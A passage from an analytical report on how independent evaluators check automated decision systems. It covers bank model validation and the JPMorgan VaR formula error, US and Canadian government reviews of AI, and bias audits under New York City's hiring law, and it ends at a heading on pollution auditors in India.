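Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began developing a new model in February 2021. The 2021 study appeared that June, so it did not cause Epic to start the work. The study may have influenced later development, since the new definition and the better results before treatment address its main criticisms, but Epic does not mention the study in its public statement.

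Hospitals were slow to switch to the revised model. According to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. That was four years after the Michigan results and almost three years after the revised model came out. The researchers could publish their findings, but they had no power to suspend the model outside their own hospitals. Each of the other organisations had to decide whether to keep it, and a hospital that had never tested the model on its own patients could reasonably hope to be one of the places where it worked.

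## US banks and public agencies: separate evaluators inside one organisation

Outside researchers had little power over the hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model, but an organisation's own evaluators may be able to get a faulty system switched off. They can see the system's data every day and may work near the manager who decides whether to keep using it, though that manager may also influence their pay. US banks have relied on such evaluators for many years, and the US and Canadian governments now require a related check before their own departments let AI influence important decisions.

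### Effective challenge

Banks use models to estimate which borrowers will repay, what their investments are worth and how much they could lose. In April 2011 two bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which set out how banks should check these models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates. That definition covered a credit-scoring program that learned from past loans, whether or not the bank called it AI.

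The central idea is "effective challenge". The regulators defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes". Under this definition, a brilliant critique that changes nothing, even when the model is faulty, is not effective challenge. It depends on three conditions:

- Incentives: the critics should want to find faults. They are more likely to if they work apart from the developers, if the bank pays them for good criticism, and if its culture tolerates them. An evaluator whose bonus rises with the number of loans has a reason to approve a lenient lending model.
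- Competence: they need the technical skill to analyse the model and enough knowledge of the business to see how staff will use it.
- Influence: they need explicit authority, standing in the bank and support from senior managers, or nobody has to act on what they find.

A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the same principles in 2017. FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) allows some flexibility in how banks organise evaluation. The evaluators, whom banks call validators, should generally not develop or use the model, or have a stake in the result of the evaluation. But developers may do some of the testing if an independent person reviews it critically and does further work. Separate reporting lines can support independence, which supervisors should judge "by actions and outcomes". IEEE's scheme would class this arrangement as internal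 and grade every kind of independence as conditional.

The guidance was firmer that validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate problems. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has resolved them. The staff who control risk should be able to restrict a model's use. Internal auditors check whether the validators are doing their job, and an auditor who has helped to validate models must not assess the overall arrangement.

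The regulators also suggested judging validation's influence by looking for a pattern of actual cases in which it led the bank to change a model or how it used one. An outsider with access to the records can check this. If there are few changes, the developers may have built good models, but a long list of serious findings with no changes shows that validation lacks influence.

### Validating a lending model

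The 2011 guidance divided validation into three parts. Suppose a bank has a model that estimates how likely each applicant is to default, meaning to stop repaying a loan. (The numbers here are invented.)

Before the bank uses the model, validators examine its conceptual soundness. They ask why the developers chose the variables, whether the data represent the bank's customers, and how much the result changes when an input changes slightly. If the developers used records of salaried employees and the bank wants to lend to taxi drivers, the validators should notice the mismatch at this stage.

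Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Validators check that the data are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without permission. They also compare the model's estimates with those of another model and study overrides, the cases in which loan officers reject the model's output. If officers often override the model and turn out to be right, the model probably needs revision.

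Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. The model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers (3%) will default within a year, and 420 do. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, and the result would be about seven standard deviations above the prediction. But a recession can cause many borrowers to default at once, so the validators have to find out whether the model is faulty or the economy got worse. In either case, the bank has underestimated its losses.

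For this comparison, called back-testing, the regulators wanted data from a period that the developers had not used. Developers often set aside part of their original data for testing, but those data usually come from the same years, so testing on them cannot establish how well the model works under new conditions. When outcomes take several years to appear, as mortgage defaults can, the bank should also track early signs such as missed payments in the first months.

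Outcomes analysis covers only the borrowers the bank accepted. As with rejected job applicants, nobody learns how the rest would have done, in this case whether they would have repaid. A lending model could therefore wrongly reject thousands of people and still predict defaults very well among the borrowers it accepted.

The regulators expected banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate material changes before introducing them. These duties also applied to models that banks bought. If the seller kept the code secret, the bank had to rely more on varying the inputs, comparing the model with others and examining results from its own customers.

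### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

Nine months after the regulators issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, introduced a faulty model that its own reviewers had approved. Its chief investment office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had a trader whom others called the London Whale because of his very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The office lost about $6 billion in 2012.

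The model calculated value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. If the VaR at the 95% level is $100 million, losses should exceed $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. The bank set VaR limits for its units, and in January 2012 the chief investment office was over its limit. The office was also preparing a new VaR model that would produce a lower figure.

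According to the report JPMorgan's management task force published in January 2013, a quantitative analyst on the trading side of the office built the model. The analyst had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support but did not get enough. A separate Model Review Group was responsible for reviewing the model and approved it at the end of January 2012.

The group's reviewers found that staff were calculating VaR on spreadsheets in a way that was "error prone", according to the magazine CFO's summary of the bank's report. The task force explained that employees copied data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. The group still approved the model, with a plan for the office to automate the calculation, but the office never did. The task force also found that the group had accepted limited back-testing and may have hurried because the office wanted a quick approval.

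One of the spreadsheets contained a wrong formula, which Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) also singles out. To measure how much a rate had changed, the analyst meant to divide the difference between the new and old values by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct result was 9.5% (10 divided by 105), but the spreadsheet gave 4.8% (10 divided by 210). Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the formula always halved the change and made the market look half as volatile.

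The Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses reported that the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million when the new model came into use. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the investigation on an investment website, describes this as a 50% cut overnight. The bank had expected the new method to give lower figures even without the formula error, and the task force could not determine exactly how much the error contributed to the drop.

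More back-testing might have exposed the problem. If daily results followed a normal distribution and the reported VaR were half the correct figure, losses would exceed it on about one day in five, or about four days in a month of 20 trading days. With a sound model, that many would occur in fewer than one month in fifty. These figures are only a guide because, as PFIe's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* points out, credit derivatives do not follow a normal distribution well.

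A correct VaR might not have stopped the trades. Insider Monkey reports that another risk model estimated possible losses of $6.3 billion, close to the eventual result, and that a key risk manager in the office dismissed the number as "garbage". SR 11-7 called for an investigation when two models disagree. By February, breaches of other risk limits had reached about 270% of the permitted amounts, and Ina Drew, who ran the office, agreed to a higher limit. The hiring company did much the same when it lowered its threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 after a bad quarter.

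### Why the review failed

The Model Review Group was structurally separate from the traders and competent enough to see that the spreadsheets were dangerous, but it had too little influence. The reviewers allowed the office to start using the model at once and repair it later, which left the office with little reason to hurry. SR 11-7 already allowed temporary exceptions in such cases, but it recommended deadlines for finishing the work and limits on the model's use in the meantime. If the approval had expired automatically on 1 March 2012 unless the office had automated the calculation, the traders would have had to do the work or go back to the old, higher figure.

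Incentives were also weak. CFO reports that some risk managers in the office did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office's practices, and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. The traders had no reason to complain about a model that made their risk look smaller. According to the 2011 guidance, users seldom question results that benefit them, so a bank also needs criticism from people outside the business line.

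The regulator, the OCC, had also missed the problem. According to Insider Monkey, it later called the bank's introduction of the model "shocking" and "absolutely unacceptable", and JPMorgan's acting chief risk officer agreed. In JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), management had already conceded that its scrutiny of the office had not kept pace.

### The revised guidance of April 2026

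On 17 April 2026, the three regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, keeps the term "effective challenge" and the three parts of validation, but is less demanding.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Validators generally do not develop or use the model and have no stake in the verdict | Challengers have "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
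| Power | Explicit authority to challenge and escalate; control staff can restrict use | Enough standing and influence to bring about changes |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Harm considered | Adverse consequences, including financial loss and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models; the FDIC's version mainly covers those with at least $1 billion in assets | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

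The new text also attributes the quality of validation to the rigour of the review "rather than" to the organisational structure of risk management. In *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the law firm Orrick reads this as playing down independence, and notes that the new text drops the detail on reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge.

The regulators have a reasonable case for putting less weight on formal separation. JPMorgan had a separate review group and still approved a spreadsheet that it knew to be unreliable. SR 11-7 itself treated independence as a means to an end. A small bank may also get a better review from its one capable statistician than from a separate committee that doesn't understand the model. But the 2026 text doesn't replace the old structural advice with a tougher test of results. It leaves out the suggestion that supervisors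 look for models that changed because of validation, and it no longer sets a yearly minimum for reviews, so validators have less to cite when they want to inspect a profitable model against its owner's wishes.

They may also get less support from regulators, who state that failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, but the harm may already have happened by then. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators in October 2026 to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

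SR 26-2 also excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets from its definition of a model. A VaR calculation is still a model, even in Excel, because it applies statistical theory. However, a bank could argue that a sheet that only prepares rates for the calculation is simple arithmetic, and JPMorgan's wrong formula was used to prepare rates. SR 26-2 omits the 2011 guidance's warning that spreadsheets are particularly prone to error.

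### Generative AI in banks

SR 26-2 applies to AI that scores borrowers or detects fraud, but not to generative AI, which produces text and other content, or to agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. The regulators say both are too new and changing too fast for this guidance, and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. The OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would soon ask banks and others for information on the subject.

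A bank could therefore have to justify a simple statistical score more thoroughly than a chatbot that helps officers decide on loans. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI. Their general duty to operate safely supports this, though it includes no specific rule on validators' independence.

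The OCC partly filled the gap in November 2026 with a framework for its bank examiners. Following an executive order published in October, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what earlier documents call AI. OCC (2026) suggests that examiners look for more independent validation, closer human oversight and stronger controls where a failure would do more harm. A simple program that can move customers' money may therefore need more scrutiny than an advanced one that drafts internal notes. Newsroom America reported that the framework is a resource for examiners and does not set new expectations for banks. The recommendations use "may" and "could" throughout their main principle, so the evaluators' independence still depends largely on the bank's own rules.

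### The US rule for federal agencies

People cannot choose a different agency when the government uses AI to decide on benefits or identify suspects. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, therefore sets minimum practices for "high-impact AI". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as rights, safety, or access to housing and jobs. The Office issued the memorandum in April 2025 and gave agencies a year to comply.

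Agencies must test such a system, assess its impact before using it, train its operators, monitor it and, where appropriate, let people appeal. The impact assessment must include a review by someone in the agency who took no part in development. The reviewer identifies gaps and concerns, and the agency must pass any comments to the official who decides whether to accept the risk, before that official signs.

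The right official receives the findings at the right time, but can sign despite a damning comment and need not answer it in writing. The memorandum encourages agencies to give this decision to someone accountable for what the AI is meant to accomplish, who knows the work well but also has the most to lose from a delay. The reviewer may work in the same office and report to the same official, since the only condition is that the reviewer did not help develop the system.

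The agency's Chief AI Officer has conflicting tasks too. This official promotes the use of AI, sets up the independent reviews, oversees compliance and can waive any of the minimum practices. A waiver requires a written finding that following the practice would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and must confirm every year that the waiver is still justified. The agency must also publish a summary of the reasons for each waiver, where law and policy allow.

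Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the Chief AI Officer approves them. The minimum practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems. For other systems, agencies must update the impact assessment "periodically", but the memorandum sets no fixed interval. They must also plan reassessments for significant modifications.

### The deadline of April 2026

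An agency that had not met the minimum practices for a system by 3 April 2026 had to stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and read agencies' published inventories of AI uses.

The Department of Veterans Affairs documented the most compliance, filling in all nine entries for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies. It also withdrew four others from active use, which exempted them from the rules. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Such withdrawals suggest that the deadline had some effect, although readers cannot tell from a completed entry whether the reviewer did more than sign a form.

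Other agencies' records were less reassuring. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact AI use had the proper safeguards, but according to its inventory, nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency was operating one high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not published updated inventories. Homeland Security was then operating Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app its agents use to identify people from photographs. These departments may have completed their reviews, but outsiders cannot check without the updated inventories.

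Some agencies avoided the duties by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, which are general office assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These changes may well be correct, because an office assistant is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. However, the reviewer examines an impact assessment, and a system that isn't classified as high-impact doesn't need one. The reviewer may therefore never examine the agency's decision to reclassify a system.

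FedScoop found only one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review. However, the department had listed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

### Peer review in Canada

Canadian federal departments first complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. The answers produce a score that places the project at one of four impact levels, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. For projects at level 2 or above, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the department to consult qualified experts and publish their review, or a plain-language summary of it, before putting the system into production.

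The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* describes who may review a department's system. Systems at impact levels 2 and 3 need at least one expert reviewer. Level 4 systems, which have very high impact, need at least two experts and two independent reports. Reviewers can come from universities, companies, other organisations or any level of government, and should normally have five years of relevant experience. The guide recommends choosing people from outside the department and discourages two departments from reviewing each other's systems. It treats payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest that the reviewer must declare. The department still chooses the reviewers and may pay them. An experiment on pollution auditors, discussed later in this report, tests this kind of arrangement.

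| | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | High-impact uses | Impact levels 2 to 4 |
| Reviewer | Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system | One expert or more; at least two at level 4 |
| Recipient of the findings | The official who accepts the risk | The Assistant Deputy Minister responsible for the programme |
| Publication | Inventory of uses; summaries of waivers and of decisions that a use is not high-impact | The review or a plain-language summary, before launch |
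| Waiver of the review | By the Chief AI Officer, who must confirm it yearly | None in the peer review guide |

Canadian reviewers begin by checking the impact level. If the department has answered the questionnaire wrongly, reviewers should not continue until the department has addressed the discrepancy. This partly closes the gap in the US rule, because a department cannot easily move a project from level 4 to level 2 without the reviewer noticing. However, no reviewer sees a project that the department has wrongly placed at level 1, so the check cannot catch that error.

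The department must respond to the findings with corrections and commitments, or give reasons for rejecting a recommendation. The Assistant Deputy Minister considers the report and the response before launch. The department can still go ahead despite objections, but the public can read them. Publishing the department's response is only recommended, so readers may learn what the expert criticised but not what the department did about it. The department can also publish just a summary of the findings for reasons of security, privacy or intellectual property. It writes that summary itself, in consultation with the reviewer.

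Canada's peer review takes place before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new impact assessment after significant modifications, which shows whether further requirements apply. Departments also review their assessments on a schedule. Neither step guarantees that an outside expert will look at the system again. If the warehouse's recruiters worked for a Canadian department and stopped reading rejected applications, the peer review already published on the government's website would still describe that safeguard.

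The publication duty was added to fill a gap. In an earlier consultation, the Government of Canada acknowledged that the directive did not require departments to publish anything about peer reviews and left their timing unclear. Participants also asked it for a public register of automated systems, stronger oversight and a study of whether the existing requirements worked. The study is still the most important of these requests, because a published review shows that an expert criticised a system, but only a comparison with the system's later versions could show whether the department acted on the criticism.

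### What gives an inside reviewer power

An internal reviewer is strongest when a system must stop unless someone can show that it is safe. SR 11-7 came close to this by advising banks not to use seriously deficient models, and M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using systems that miss its minimum practices. But its review requirement is met once a review exists, so a system with a scathing review may continue if an official signs. A better rule would require the official to answer each serious objection in writing and send unresolved ones to someone above the programme.

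Evaluators have needed more than separation from the developers, as JPMorgan's Model Review Group showed, and more than a direct route to the decision-maker. Canada's reviewers cannot stop a launch, but publication gives their objections some weight with a department that fears embarrassment. Banks keep validation reports confidential, so their validators usually lack this advantage. They depend on senior managers and, until 2026, could also warn that an examiner might criticise the bank for ignoring them.

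The FDIC has said that model risk is "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole", so a director who wants to avoid another $6 billion loss has a reason to support the validator who finds the wrong formula. This reason is much weaker when the harm falls on somebody else. If a lending model wrongly rejects one good applicant in twenty, the bank loses a little interest, but a rejected applicant may miss out on a home. Fair lending laws still forbid discrimination, but a validator who follows SR 26-2's definition of model risk could honestly record the mistake as minor.

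## New York City's hiring law: yearly audits by an independent auditor

Employers, like banks, lose little when a program wrongly rejects someone. The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to try to make them check for such errors anyway. Employers may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. The law took effect on 5 July 2023 and was the first in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. In principle, these auditors are a stronger check than the bank validators, because they come from outside the company and the public can read their results.

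### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that predicts how well candidates will do or sorts them into groups, if a computer at least partly chose the inputs or their weights. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this to cases in which the employer does one of three things with the resulting score, label or ranking:

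- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

A tool that only decides who gets an interview is covered, but one that merely transcribes interviews is not.

Two employers can therefore buy the same ranking program and have different duties. One interviews the 50 applicants at the top of the list and needs an audit. The other tells its recruiters to weigh the ranking and their own reading of each application equally, so it doesn't need an audit, even if the recruiters follow the ranking almost every time. Each employer decides which description fits its own process, and applicants cannot check that decision.

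### Who counts as independent

The rule requires an auditor who can exercise "objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. It excludes anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the tool's vendor or an employer that uses the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either.

These conditions provide part of what engineers call technical independence. Financial independence is weaker, because the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The limits on employment and financial interests apply only during the audit, so an auditor may hope for a job or a larger contract afterwards.

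The rule sets the minimum calculation, which prevents a client from asking for a more flattering formula. But Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rule lets the auditor decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may also exclude some past data, such as a particular period, if the published summary discloses this. In one of the Department's examples, the vendor collects data from several employers and gives it to the auditor.

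### The impact ratio

Auditors calculate a group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, such as Black women. They do not have to test for discrimination by age or disability. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and does not determine whether an employer broke the law.

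If a tool gives scores, auditors instead compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

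Missing data can also change the result. Auditors leave people whose sex or race is unknown out of the calculation and report only how many there were. If the first example had 20 more applicants of unknown sex, all of them women the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues found that, once they allowed for such gaps, tools in the published audits could often fall below the four-fifths mark.

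### What employers must publish and what they may ignore

The employer must post a summary in the employment section of its website, or link to one there. The summary gives the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants in each group, the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. It must stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. An auditor may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the group's size and rate.

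Local Law 144 requires an employer to notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, though a notice on its website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process if one is available, but the law does not require the employer to offer one.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In another of the Department's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under the law, an employer could publish that result and keep using the tool unchanged, although someone might sue the employer under other discrimination laws.

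The law also does not require continuous monitoring. An audit remains valid for a year, even if the vendor retrains the tool every month. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires monitoring after sale and a new assessment after a substantial modification.

### A search of 391 employers' websites

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the audits a few months after the law took effect. They drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had hired recent Cornell University graduates, so the sample over-represents professional jobs. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites and their profiles on two job sites for up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then verified the students' findings and asked employers to correct any errors.

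Eighteen employers (5%) had published an audit and 13 (3%) had published a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often ran out of time. They could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The researchers warn against concluding that about 95% of employers broke the law. They coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no sign of compliance but cannot call it a violation, because they do not know whether the law applies. When the students found no audit, the employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or it may have commissioned an audit and withheld the result. It may also have posted the audit where the students did not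 look.

More audits have been published since then. After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports by early November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. This software often includes automated ranking or screening, but nobody knows how much of it meets the city's definition.

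### Violation or exemption

Many employers seem to have considered themselves exempt. Of the 26 that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. However, a company that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to reply.

Some companies also appear to have withheld audits deliberately. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Several auditors said that clients with a tool covered by the law had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Any of these clients that kept using the tool broke the law. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

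An employer can have a financial reason to hide a bad result. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit that relies on the employer's own published figures could cost much more. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. This incentive may explain the difference. The auditors sell a service to companies with this problem and may overstate it, but they have also seen unpublished results.

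Each explanation is therefore true of some employers, but the available evidence cannot show how many belong to each group. The city could find out by asking employers which tools they use and how much weight they give them. The EU AI Act makes such an inquiry easier because a provider that considers its system exempt must document why, whereas New York's rule does not require employers to record their reasons.

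### Auditing with the client's data

The interviews also show how much formally independent auditors depended on the companies they audited. The law places its duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data. One auditor described having to be "aggressive" with a vendor to get the data, and others said that confidentiality agreements had blocked access. The city also gave little guidance on choosing a sample, and one interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could very easily pick rows that would produce excellent results.

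Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or race. Auditors often guessed these from names, although Groves and colleagues note that the city's rules prohibit this. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is female, so the resulting impact ratio was of very little use for assessing the tool.

Practitioners disagreed about what independence required. Some employers did their audits in-house because they considered another department independent enough. This seems to contradict the rule, which disqualifies anyone who works for the employer during the audit. Many interviewees audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some also sold advice on fixing the problems they found, while others thought an auditor should never give advice. One who favoured closer contact said a client needed help organising its data before it could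 be audited well. That is a fair point, but an auditor who helps prepare the data is then partly checking her own work.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received very few. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the Department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was advised to complain to the employer in question. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because rejected applicants rarely know that an employer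 used an automated tool, let alone that the tool needed an audit.

The Department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. The Department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. They seem to have missed faults even when they had the audits to review. The 17 findings do not explain why other employers published nothing, since all 32 companies had published something.

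The Department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had identified. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second argument is weak because the Department had hardly looked for such evidence.

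The sources disagree about whether the Department could have started investigations itself. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so, whereas the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed. Either way, the Department needs no special power to read employers' websites.

### What changed in 2026

The Department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the Department also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine's AI strategy emphasises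 enforcing existing laws.

These are signs of capacity and intent, but there is less to report on Local Law 144 itself. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), published in August, still referred to "quiet enforcement activity", mentioned no fines, and described the same audit duty as in 2023. In January, the city adopted New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including how it hires them. It does not change the audit duty.

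### Why independent yearly audits can remain procedural

Local Law 144 lets an employer use a tool once it has obtained a recent audit, published the summary and given notice, whether the tool's lowest impact ratio is 1.00 or 0.33. The law therefore does not make the audit a substantive review. The auditor's independence makes the ratio more trustworthy, but the law leaves the employer to decide whether to act on a low one.

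Repeating the audit every year does not solve this, because nobody has to compare the new result with the old one or explain a decline. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often posted the new audit at the same web address, which erased the previous one. A job seeker in 2025 might then not know whether a ratio of 0.75 was an improvement or the third bad result in a row.

Two scholars described similar patterns long before this law. Michael Power, a British accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had spread through public life faster than evidence that it worked. Auditors can seldom examine everything an organisation does, so they check its procedures and records. Organisations then learn to produce records that are easy to check, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures outsiders whether or not the organisation's work is good.

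Several facts fit Power's account. Auditors check the tools, the Department checks the audits and the Comptroller checks the Department, yet Local Law 144 does not require any of them to repair a tool. The work has also become routine enough to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm built to streamline compliance. However, building it also led them to identify weaknesses in the law's metrics and data requirements. The law also reassured people at first. Gerchick and colleagues quote news reports from 2023 saying that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", which the law never required.

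Other facts do not fit Power's account of audits as empty ritual. Power was mainly concerned with audits of procedures, but a bias audit measures how a tool treats people. Some employers also paid for an audit and then withheld it. They would have had no reason to do so if the audit were an empty ritual, so they evidently thought the figures could hurt them.

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how employers respond to civil rights laws that leave key terms vague. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that employers create visible structures, such as diversity policies and complaint offices, which managers and lawyers come to treat as compliance even if hiring and pay stay the same. Judges may eventually do so too, accepting the existence of a policy as evidence that the employer did not discriminate, so the organisations that a law regulates help to decide what it means.

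Edelman's account explains the dispute over scope well. People who knew how the rules were drafted told Groves and colleagues that vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools. Employers then decided whether their own tools met that definition, and worked out with their auditors what independence meant in practice. But her account also implies that many employers would display an audit as proof of good faith, and very few did, probably because an audit, unlike a diversity policy, contains numbers that a rejected applicant could use in court.

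Judges may come to accept such structures later, and in another state. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires notice of automated hiring tools but no bias audits, and lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. That provision could encourage careful testing, but it could also help an employer that ignored a bad test result, unless judges ask what the employer did after the test.

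### The value of published ratios

Defenders of publication can argue that a figure may be useful even if it has no legal consequence. Local Law 144 made it possible for Gerchick and colleagues to combine 116 audits into an open dataset, compare them with the four-fifths rule and show how much missing data might matter. One auditor in the interviews said the reports could also support lawsuits or action by regulators. Another doubted that an applicant could ever meet the burden of proof, but a published ratio at least gives the applicant's lawyer a starting point for a case.

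Audits may also affect companies internally. One auditor said clients went from denial to despair to acceptance as they saw their results. Others said the law had led clients to document how their systems worked and give more staff a say in how the company used AI. These accounts come from people who sell such services, and nobody has measured whether the tools became fairer.

There is a case against a strict pass mark. In one of the Department's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. If the law banned every tool below 0.80, a single applicant would sometimes decide whether a tool was banned, and employers would have another reason to hide bad results or choose favourable data. Requiring employers to explain a low ratio and test again would avoid some of these problems and still make them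 respond.

If employers publish mainly good results, a dataset of published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Groves et al. and Gerchick et al. both recommend a central public repository, which would also preserve old audits when employers post new ones. The repository would reveal employers that consider themselves exempt only if those employers, too, had to file a statement naming the tool and explaining how they use it.

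## An experiment on pollution auditors in India: who chooses and pays

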